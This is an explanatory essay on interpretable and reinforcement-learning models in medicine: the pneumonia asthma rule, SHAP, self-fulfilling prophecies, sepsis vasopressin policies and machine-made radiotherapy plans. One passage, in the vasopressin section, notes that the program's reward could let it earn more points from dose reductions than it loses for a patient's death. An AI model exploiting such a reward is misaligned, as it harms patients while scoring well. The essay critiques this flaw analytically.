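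Before they tested anything on patients, the researchers could see from how the data had been collected that a model might misjudge some groups, but they needed a readable model to find out which. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that a model built only from hospital patients relies on the assumption that people at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and added that it would be unethical to check it by randomly choosing who went home, since some very ill patients would miss the hospital care they needed.

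They later used a second set of records that included people treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that a neural network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients. Only five of the 394 died, had severe complications or needed intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. But 132 of the 394 had actually been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The researchers estimated that the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States, assuming those patients would have done just as well at home.

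### A model that people can read and edit

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read how each input affects the output. It gives points for each fact about a patient and adds them up:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

The training program fits each f to the data, and a doctor can look at it as a graph. Points above zero raise the risk and points below zero lower it. Ten further terms, like g, each cover a pair of facts. The model needs these because cancer, for example, adds more risk for young patients than for old ones. A standard formula turns the total into a probability:

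risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 points, which would raise the risk to about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the risk from 10% to at least about 23%.

The points on the graph for asthma were below zero, so anyone who looked could see that the model still treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. The researchers could delete the term or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk. They also found two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because doctors treat such patients sooner and more aggressively. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the database recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

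This is good evidence for using models that people can read, but editing them is hard. If the researchers delete the asthma term, the model treats asthma patients like everyone else, although they may be in much more danger at home. An expert has to estimate how much more, because the records can't show it. If the researchers instead remove asthma from the data and retrain the model, part of the effect could move to a related variable, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model's graphs can change in this way, and that they show correlations, which may not be causal.

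People also noticed the asthma rule only because it contradicted what doctors already knew. If good treatment had instead made a very dangerous illness look only slightly dangerous, the graph would have shown a small increase in risk, and a doctor might well have approved it.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The usual objection, which London makes, is that using a less accurate model leads to more deaths. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting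 them improved the predictions significantly.

The pneumonia results mostly support Rudin. Researchers often measure risk models by their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. On the 14,199 patients, the interpretable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Caruana and colleagues say that the old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would give it about the same AUC as the interpretable model.

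On the second set of records, the rules, which people can read, did nearly as well as the network. They scored 0.851, according to Cooper and colleagues, and the difference from the network's 0.863 was not statistically significant. Logistic regression scored only 0.774 when the researchers trained it on all 1,601 patients, down from 0.829 when they used 800. More data should not make a model that much worse, so the fault was probably in how they built the regression model.

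Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, agree with Rudin that medical models should be interpretable, but concede that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on images or the activity of thousands of genes. For such data, they prefer more complex models made of parts that people recognise. One of their examples predicts a tumour's volume by grouping genes into known biological pathways and weighting each pathway. It was at least as accurate as random forests and used far fewer inputs. For images, they suggest networks that compare a new picture with typical examples and show the doctor which ones it resembles. These cases show that interpretable models can sometimes match the accuracy of less interpretable ones, but Bektaş and Gönen chose them to support their argument, so the examples don't show how often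 this happens.

Evidence that opaque models do better is often weak too. In a review of cancer research in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026) complain that many studies don't test a model on patients from elsewhere or compare it with established methods. One model they list predicts lung cancer survival with AUCs of about 0.95, but its developers built it from 352 patients and never tested it on an independent group. It might be less accurate in another hospital, so we can't tell from those AUCs what doctors would lose by using a simpler model.

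For records with a few dozen meaningful facts, it seems reasonable to expect developers to try a readable model first and to justify using anything else. Rudin accepts that neural networks do much better on images, though some interpretability can be built into them. The ordinary risk groups for prostate cancer suggest that even with images, it is worth comparing a neural network with a readable model.

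### Saliency maps and feature attributions

Developers who keep an opaque model often add a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain the model's output afterwards. For an image, this is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts that most affected the output. For a patient's record, it is often a feature attribution, which scores each fact by how much it contributed to the output.

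Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network used, but not how the network used it. In one example, the map explaining why a photograph might be labeled a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it might be labeled a flute. Someone who saw only the first map might think the network had good reasons for its answer. Likewise, a map of a prostate biopsy could highlight a group of glands without showing a pathologist why those glands made a positive label more likely, or whether the label was right.

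Feature attributions leave out something similar. SHAP, a popular method, starts from a typical patient and changes one fact at a time to match the real patient. It records how much each change alters the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order of changes. Suppose that a model gives these risks of death, which are invented:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 10% | 12% |
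| Old | 14% | 22% |

To explain the 22% for an old patient with a fever, start from a young patient without one. Changing the age first adds 4 points, and the fever then adds 8. In the other order, the fever adds 2 points and the age then adds 10. The averages are:

Age: (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7 points

Fever: (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 points

A second model might always add 7 points for old age and 5 for a fever. It would also give this patient a risk of 22%, and SHAP would give the same explanation. But for an old patient without a fever, the first model predicts 14% and the second 17%. A doctor who saw only the explanation couldn't tell which model had produced it, or whether 22% was the right risk.

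Some explanations describe the model incorrectly. Rudin points out that if an explanation matched an opaque model completely, it would be a readable copy, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Even when its predictions match, it may rely on different facts than the model does. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the model had used race.

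Still, these methods can help developers find faults. If the pneumonia researchers had been able to run SHAP on their neural network, they would probably have seen that asthma lowered its predictions of risk. But for a single patient, the explanation would have been "low risk, partly because of asthma". This would have described the prediction accurately, but the prediction would have been dangerous to follow. To see the danger, a doctor would have needed to know that most asthma patients had been in intensive care, which was not among the 46 facts.

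### Accurate models that harm patients

The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule before it could hurt anyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that some models can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

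Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, everyone treated | 70 | 40 |
| Alive after six months, only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die. To find the AUC, pair every survivor with every patient who died, and count the pairs in which the survivor had the better forecast. Pairs with equal forecasts count as half. There are 9,900 pairs in each case:

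Before: (70 × 60 + ½ × 4,500) ÷ 9,900 ≈ 0.65

After: (70 × 80 + ½ × 3,700) ÷ 9,900 ≈ 0.75

The model looks better because patients with bad forecasts now do even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They prove it can happen in a simple setting, where doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If a treatment helps both groups but doctors stop giving it to the group with the worse forecast, that group is harmed and the AUC doesn't fall. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the proof doesn't show how often this happens in them.

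A useful model can also look less accurate after doctors start using it. Suppose they give statins to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks, so the predictions seem wrong. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might drop a model that was saving lives. The asthma rule would also have lowered the AUC, but because asthma patients sent home as low-risk would have died more often than predicted.

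Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as they did before, or the treatment has no effect on the patients for whom they changed it. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, but only 20% would. The hospital would notice the gap, but other changes at the hospital could also have caused it.

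Doctors can make the same mistake without a computer. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss doctors who withdraw life support from coma patients because they expect a poor outcome. The patients die, so the doctors can't find out whether they were wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that models could make this worse by learning from the results of their own advice, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions affected. That might help, but patients whose doctors ignored a bad prediction are probably unusual, and their records could mislead a model in other ways.

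The radiotherapy model is completely readable, since it uses only one fact. An oncologist might notice the mistake, but only if they knew how treatment affects fast-growing tumours. So making models readable isn't enough to prevent this kind of harm.

### Testing what happens when doctors use a model

In a preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) say that the best test is a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without a model, then compares how the two groups' patients do. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar trial for pneumonia in 1997. This design avoids the ethical problem of sending patients home at random, because doctors still make each decision. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors with access to a model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming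 patients.

Researchers can run such a trial whether or not anyone can read the model, but they could miss harm to a small group. Suppose a trial had 1,743 patients, and doctors treated half of them using a model that sent everyone with asthma home. If one patient in twenty had asthma, that half would include about 44 people with asthma. At the death rates invented earlier, about nine of them would die instead of three. Researchers would expect about 96 deaths in that half anyway, at a death rate of 11%, so they could easily mistake six more for chance. If they could read the model and see how it treated asthma, they would know to count those patients separately.

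## Drug doses and schedules learned by reinforcement learning

The pneumonia models made one forecast for each patient. But many treatments involve a series of decisions, such as whether to raise a dose this morning, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next one. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning for making such decisions. A program tries actions, gets points based on the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more points. Researchers have used this method to work out when to pause a cancer drug and when to start a drug for dangerously low blood pressure.

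### States, actions, rewards and policies

The state is the information the program has about the patient at one moment, such as blood pressure and current dose. The action is what the program does, and the reward is the number of points it then gets. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. It can be as simple as "treat if the fever is above 39°C" or as complex as a neural network that nobody can follow.

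The program looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time. It usually counts later points for less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward point 100 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a point now. People choose γ and the rewards, so they decide how the program weighs a small benefit today against a death next week.

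A reinforcement learning program may fail many times before it learns a good treatment, which would endanger patients, so researchers train it on simulated patients or on the records of real ones. *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution* (2019), which uses simulation to study drug resistance, points out that records limit a program to treatments doctors have already tried. A program trained in simulation can try anything, but it may learn something that is true only of the simulation.

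### Learning when to pause a cancer drug

Doctors usually give cancer drugs at the highest dose a patient can tolerate. If the cancer has spread, this often stops working because a few cells resist the drug and multiply once it has killed the others. In adaptive therapy, doctors pause the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, so that these compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients. The aim is to control the tumour for longer, without trying to cure it.

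A pilot trial tried this in 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. Doctors gave abiraterone until the tumour had shrunk by half, stopped until it was back to its original size, and then started again. According to Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy*, the median time before the cancer progressed was 19.2 months longer than in similar past patients who took the drug continuously, and the men used 46% less of it. But the trial wasn't randomised, and only 4 of the 17 had long-term control of their cancer.

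Halving the tumour is only a rule of thumb. Gallagher and colleagues, a team from Oxford and the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, trained a neural network to find better times to pause. They simulated tumours with two equations, one for the number of sensitive cells, S, and one for the number of resistant cells, R:

change in S per day = aS × (1 − (S + R)/K) × (1 − cD) − mS

change in R per day = bR × (1 − (S + R)/K) − nR

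The letters a and b are the rates at which the two kinds of cell multiply when they have plenty of room, and m and n are their natural death rates. K is the largest number of cells the tumour's surroundings can support. D is 1 when the patient is taking the drug and 0 otherwise, and c is the strength of the drug. Gallagher and colleagues set c at 1.5, so during treatment the factor 1 − cD is −0.5 and the sensitive cells die off. The drug doesn't appear in the second equation because it has no direct effect on resistant cells.

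The drug does affect resistant cells indirectly, because killing sensitive cells reduces crowding. Suppose the carrying capacity, K, is 100 million cells, and there are 70 million sensitive cells (S) and 1 million resistant cells (R). The crowding factor, 1 − (S + R)/K, is then 0.29. At the study's growth rate of 0.027 a day, and with no natural deaths, the resistant cells would double in about three months. If the drug cuts the sensitive cells to 20 million, the factor rises to 0.79 and the resistant cells would double in about one month.

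The network received only the size of the tumour and gave a probability of treating. It earned 0.1 points for each step before the tumour progressed, which meant growing to 20% above its original size, and another 0.05 for each of those steps if the patient was off the drug. It lost 0.1 points when the tumour progressed and earned 5 if the patient lasted 30 years. If a virtual patient lasted 24 steps before progression, half of them off the drug, the network would earn 2.4 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.9 points before discounting.

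In the first virtual patient, the tumour progressed after 450 days on continuous treatment, 662 days under the halving rule, and an average of 745 days under the network's schedule. The network made a decision every day in this test. It did even better when trained with less frequent decisions, perhaps because each decision then had a clearer effect.

The researchers next fitted their equations to the records of seven men whose cancer had progressed in a Canadian trial of intermittent hormone therapy. In the simulation of patient 25, a network adjusted to his tumour delayed progression by 2.3 years compared with the halving rule. Gallagher and colleagues write that some of the seven had no significant delay, though they needed less of the drug. The University of Oxford's *Study demonstrates how AI can develop more personalised cancer treatment strategies* therefore slightly overstates the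 result when it says that the method delayed relapse for every patient in the test group.

### Replacing the network with a rule

Since the network has only one input, its entire policy fits on one graph. Gallagher and colleagues plotted the probability of treatment against tumour size and got an S-shaped curve. For the first virtual patient, the network almost always treated when the tumour was above 83% of its original size and usually paused the drug below that.

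They then replaced the network with a simple rule that gave the drug only when the tumour was above that size. Raising this threshold made the tumour more likely to progress before the next decision, while lowering it meant the drug killed too many of the sensitive cells that were holding back the resistant ones. The best threshold ranged from 73% to 100% of the tumour's original size across the seven men. In simulation, these simple rules did about as well as the networks they came from.

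This is much better than most post hoc explanations, because the rule can replace the network. Gallagher and colleagues propose that doctors follow the threshold rather than the network. A new patient would first go through one cycle of the halving rule to show how his tumour responds. The researchers would then fit the equations to his results, retrain the network for about 20 minutes on a laptop, and give his doctor a threshold. In a later talk, *Evolving Treatment Paradigms* (2025), Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues proposed using the same first cycle to predict which patients will benefit from adaptive therapy.

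The network's policy was easier to understand because the problem was simple. Mathematicians had already shown that a similar strategy is best for tumours that follow equations like these, so the network found something people could have worked out. Gallagher and colleagues hope to use the method with several drugs or doses, where the mathematics becomes too hard. But a network for that would probably need more inputs, and its policy might not reduce to a threshold.

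### What the simulations can't show

A readable rule can still be wrong. In the equations, sensitive cells never become resistant and the cancer never spreads. Both happen in real tumours, and are more likely in larger ones. The network keeps the tumour fairly large, so the simulation leaves out some of the main dangers of its strategy. Gallagher and colleagues mention these dangers, but only testing in patients can show whether they outweigh the benefit.

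The simulations also treat the level of PSA in a man's blood as an exact measure of his tumour, which it isn't, and leave out where the cells are in the tumour. When the researchers tested a trained network on a different published set of equations, it still beat the halving rule, by 1,506 days to 1,119. That is encouraging, although those equations leave out location too.

Small differences between patients and short delays in appointments could matter a lot. A network trained on one virtual patient did worse than the halving rule when cells died slightly more slowly than in training, because the tumour then grew back faster. With the network trained on patient 25, appointments averaging less than a week late cut the time before progression by at least 20%. Training on several virtual patients made the network more robust, but its more cautious threshold suited slow-growing tumours less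 well.

In a simulation, the best policy still depends on which actions researchers allow. *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment* returns to patient 25 and lets a network choose, for each 30-day cycle, between no drug and a fixed number of days of treatment. Treating for only part of the cycle tended to delay progression longer than treating for all 30 days, and a network limited to zero or 30 days could not have found those schedules.

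### The AI Clinician

For sepsis, researchers have mostly trained programs on hospital records. Doctors give patients fluids to raise their blood pressure. If that isn't enough, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts the hospital death rate from septic shock at over 40% and says the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still in dispute.

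In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. They trained it on the records of 17,083 patients treated in intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The program divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, which group patients with similar measurements.

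The program learned by policy iteration. It uses patient records to estimate how often patients in each state moved to each other state after a given dose. It starts with any policy, which assigns a dose to each state, and calculates the expected total reward from every state. It then switches to doses that would increase that reward, and repeats this until no switch helps. The result is a table of 750 states and their doses, which anyone could read. But the states are statistical groups with no medical names, and the best dose for one depends on estimates for many others, so a doctor can't easily tell why the program recommends it.

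According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients survived most often when the doses they received were close to its recommendations, and did worse the more their doses differed.

This pattern could appear even if the advice were useless. Doctors often give extreme doses to patients who are dying. If a program recommends moderate doses to everyone, its advice will differ most from the actual treatment among dying patients, whatever the doses do. Sorting patients into states removes some of this confounding, but two patients in the same state may differ in ways that a doctor can see at the bedside but that aren't in the program's data.

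Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that reinforcement learning for sepsis faces "a severe evaluation challenge" because people understand the illness too poorly to be sure which treatments to reward or whether the final policy is good. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

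### Judging a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under another. A common method is importance sampling, which gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) ÷ n

V is the estimated average reward under the new policy, n is the number of patients, and Gᵢ is the total reward that patient i actually had. The weight wᵢ comes from multiplying one fraction for each of the T decisions in that patient's record:

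wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) ÷ b(a_T|s_T)]

Here s₁ is the patient's state at the first decision and a₁ is what the doctor did. π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the new policy would do the same in that state, and b(a₁|s₁) is the probability that doctors would, which researchers estimate from the records.

Suppose that a policy always has one definite recommendation, and that doctors follow it by chance half the time at each of 10 decisions. Each fraction is 1 ÷ ½ = 2 when the doctor's action matches and 0 when it doesn't. A record that matches throughout gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one mismatch anywhere brings the weight down to 0. The share of records that match throughout is:

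(½)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,024

With 10,240 patients, the entire estimate would depend on about 10 of them. If three of those 10 died, the estimated death rate would be 30%, and one more death would raise it to 40%.

In practice, researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This weighted version usually makes the estimate steadier, but it can't make up for having only a few matching records. The number of those falls quickly as a policy moves away from what doctors do:

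| Chance that doctors match the policy at each decision | Records out of 10,000 that match at all 10 decisions |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3,487 |
| 70% | about 282 |
| 50% | about 10 |
| 30% | about 0.06 |

A policy that nearly always agrees with doctors is easy to check, but it can't improve much on them. The further a policy departs from their practice, the more it could help or harm patients, and there may be no records to show which it would do. If doctors never do what the policy recommends, b is 0 and the formula fails.

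The method also assumes that the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If doctors withheld a drug because a patient looked close to death but didn't record that, the weights will be wrong however many patients there are. A program could then learn something like the asthma rule, and it might pass off-policy evaluation.

A missing explanation does the most harm here, because it keeps doctors from checking whether a policy makes sense where it departs from their own practice. They could at least do that with a readable policy.

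### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually give norepinephrine as the first vasopressor in septic shock, and the second is often vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, but the best time to add it is uncertain.

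Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. The program determined each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin, using facts about the patient and 14 measurements that changed over time. They then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

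The program would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 instead of 0.37. The odds of death were 19% lower in hours when doctors did what the program would have done (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that were the true effect on overall deaths, a death rate of 40% would fall to about 35%.

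That would be a large benefit, but the evidence for it is weak. At least 5,698 patients for whom the program recommended vasopressin never got it. Among 2,362 for whom it was recommended and who did get it, only 338 started in the recommended hour. The program also scored better under importance sampling, but the score is in points on the program's own reward scale, which don't translate directly into lives saved.

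The result also depended on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks, gave all parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95. To their credit, they reported this and ran two checks for confounding, neither of which found a significant problem. But they calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both treatment and death by a ratio of about 1.46, which isn't very large.

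Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list several such factors that the program lacked, including whether patients got the right antibiotics in time and whether surgeons had dealt with the source of infection. They also criticise the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine. If a patient's dose fell in 21 separate hours and the patient then died, the program could gain more points from the reductions than it lost for the death.

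Murray and colleagues argue that the researchers should have tried much lower values of γ, because even 0.90 strongly favours long-term results. Their claim about 0.90 seems wrong for a program with hourly decisions, because a death 24 hours away would count for only 0.90²⁴, or about 8%, of its full weight.

Murray and colleagues make a stronger point about comparisons. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the program with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine goes above 0.7, and all three were linked to more deaths than doctors' ordinary decisions. But these rules start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, so Murray and colleagues propose comparing the program with a threshold of 0.25 instead. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the program learned something subtle about individual patients or mainly learned to start vasopressin early.

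A post hoc explanation doesn't settle this. Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP and found that the most influential factors were the time since shock began, the severity of organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and the level of lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. A doctor would probably consider the same four, but the list gives no threshold to follow, unlike the rule from the Oxford cancer network.

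Other evidence suggests caution. Murray and colleagues cite pooled randomised trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by about 5%, but the confidence interval includes no effect. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another study of records and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than the hour vasopressin starts. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that the program's results don't show that it makes these decisions better than doctors.

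### Testing a policy on patients

Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe a trial of a rule for starting vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated every month between two rules. Under one, nurses started vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1, and under the other they waited until 0.4. The researchers randomly assigned which rule each hospital used first. Doctors could depart from the rule, but the researchers planned to count all patients under the rule in force when they entered the trial. Otherwise, doctors' decisions about whom to exempt could have reintroduced confounding.

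In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor recovery in a study of 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals. The study was almost certainly this trial.

The trial didn't test the program by Kalimouttou and colleagues, which might still help by choosing when to start vasopressin for each patient. But the program mostly recommended giving vasopressin to more patients and starting it at lower doses of norepinephrine. If that prevented close to one death in eight, as the records suggested, a trial of this size would probably have shown some benefit. The result makes it more likely that confounding explains much of the 0.81.

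HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the program in hospitals. They could test it there with the same design. They would finalize the program beforehand and randomly assign each hospital to begin with a month of the program's advice or a month of ordinary care. During ordinary care, the program would run without showing anyone its recommendations. The researchers could then identify the patients for whom it disagreed with doctors and compare their outcomes between the two kinds of month. Any benefit or harm should be easiest to find in these patients.

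A policy that departs sharply from ordinary practice is easier to evaluate in such a trial than from records, because more patients get different treatment. It may also be more dangerous, so an independent committee would need to monitor deaths during the trial. Small benefits would take far more patients to detect. Peltan and colleagues calculated that 2,050 patients would usually be enough to detect a fall in the death rate of 5.4 percentage points. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, so a fall of 2 points would take about 15,000.

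Adding a third kind of month, in which nurses start vasopressin at 0.25, would be worthwhile. If patients did just as well under that rule, hospitals would have little reason to use a program that nobody can understand.

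## Radiotherapy plans made by machine and the doctors who must approve them

A radiotherapy plan is easier to judge than a program's recommendation to give vasopressin this hour, which a doctor can't assess just by looking at it. The plan maps how much radiation each part of the body will receive, so a specialist can see whether the tumour gets too little or a healthy organ too much. Doctors at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto have treated men with machine-made plans since about 2020. They can inspect each plan before using it, even though they can't follow how the program arrived at it.

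### How the program makes a plan

Before radiotherapy, staff use a scan to outline the tumour and the organs they want to spare. A trained planner then tries different beam angles and settings until the dose looks right. This is slow, and the result depends partly on the planner's experience.

The Toronto program works from past cases instead. Its developers trained it on the plans of 99 men already treated for prostate cancer, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an announcement from UHN, the hospital's parent network. For each new patient, the program finds the most similar of these men and infers a treatment from theirs. It learned what counts as similar from thousands of features of the scans, far too many for a doctor to keep track of.

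*A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) describes a related program for brain tumours at the same hospital. The program first predicts an ideal dose map for the patient. Planning software then searches for settings that come close to that map and that the radiation machine can deliver. A physicist and a second planner check the chosen plan, and staff test it on a dummy before the patient's first session. None of these steps requires knowing why the program predicted that map.

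### When the plans were for real patients

Chris McIntosh, Tom Purdie and their colleagues published a test of the prostate program in *Nature Medicine* in June 2021. For each of 100 men, an oncologist compared a plan from the program with one from a human planner, without knowing which was which. The oncologist judged whether each plan was acceptable and chose one. The first 50 men had already finished treatment, so nothing depended on the choice. The other 50 were about to start. Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results for each group:

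| | Past patients | Patients about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Program's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Program's plan chosen | 83% | 61% |

The program also cut the median time to produce a plan from 118 hours to 47.

Purdie offers an explanation for the fall from 83% to 61% in an interview with Borfitz (2021), *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*. When the two plans were about equally good, doctors treating a real patient seem to have gone back to the kind of plan they had used before. Distrust of machines is another possible explanation, but only if the oncologists could recognise the program's plans. Purdie's explanation is plausible, and it suggests that tests on old cases can overestimate how often doctors will accept a program's advice.

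With about 50 men in each group, the results are consistent with a true fall of roughly 5 to 39 percentage points. The groups also contained different men, and slightly fewer of the program's plans were acceptable in the second group, so those plans may have been a little worse.

McIntosh said in the announcement that the team had shown AI "can be better than human judgement" for this treatment. But the study relied on people's ratings to measure quality, and it didn't show that men treated with the program's plans had fewer side effects or lived longer. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, the company whose planning software the hospital uses.

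Despite the lower figure, most of the hospital's prostate cancer patients were getting machine-made plans by the time the results came out. Purdie thinks this was because doctors saw the plans in their usual software and format. Building the program took about six months, but validating it and getting the staff comfortable with it took more than two years.

In the brain tumour study, doctors showed no clear preference for either kind of plan. Tsang and colleagues enrolled 61 patients, nine of them under 21. For most patients, the oncologist chose between one machine-made plan and two human ones. Oncologists chose the machine's plan for 22 patients, compared with about 21 expected by chance. They rated 54 of 58 machine-made plans (93%) and 103 of 110 human ones (94%) acceptable. The machine-made plans gave healthy brain tissue about 1 gray less radiation on average and the lenses of the eyes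 slightly more, but the study couldn't show whether either difference matters to patients.

The oncologists also tried to guess which plan the machine had made. They were right about half the time, compared with about a third by chance. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but some of them may have recognised the machine's work.

Preferences vary between doctors too. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared automatic and human plans for 16 cases and disagreed on five, although they found all the automatic plans acceptable. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three specialists reviewed plans for 20 patients and rated the automatic plan better in 45 of 60 reviews. Often several plans are good enough, so a doctor who rejects the machine's plan for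 another good one probably does the patient no harm.

### Changing the dose for lung and liver cancer

A choice of dose is harder to check than a choice between finished plans. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues asked doctors how much radiation to give for the rest of a patient's treatment, then showed them a program's advice and asked again. The program, ARCliDS, learned through reinforcement learning to adjust the dose partway through treatment, depending on how the tumour and healthy tissue have responded. Nine doctors each considered eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight doctors each considered nine with liver cancer, making 72 decisions for each disease.

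The doctors also saw how certain the program was and a graph showing, for each dose, the chances of controlling the tumour and of harming healthy tissue. They then changed 41 of the lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the liver decisions (47%). That difference could easily be due to chance, although *Will Experts Use Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Making Cancer Treatment Decisions?*, a summary by the US National Cancer Institute, reports that doctors were more likely to change their minds about lung cancer. About three-quarters of the lung changes raised the dose, while about three-quarters of the liver changes lowered it.

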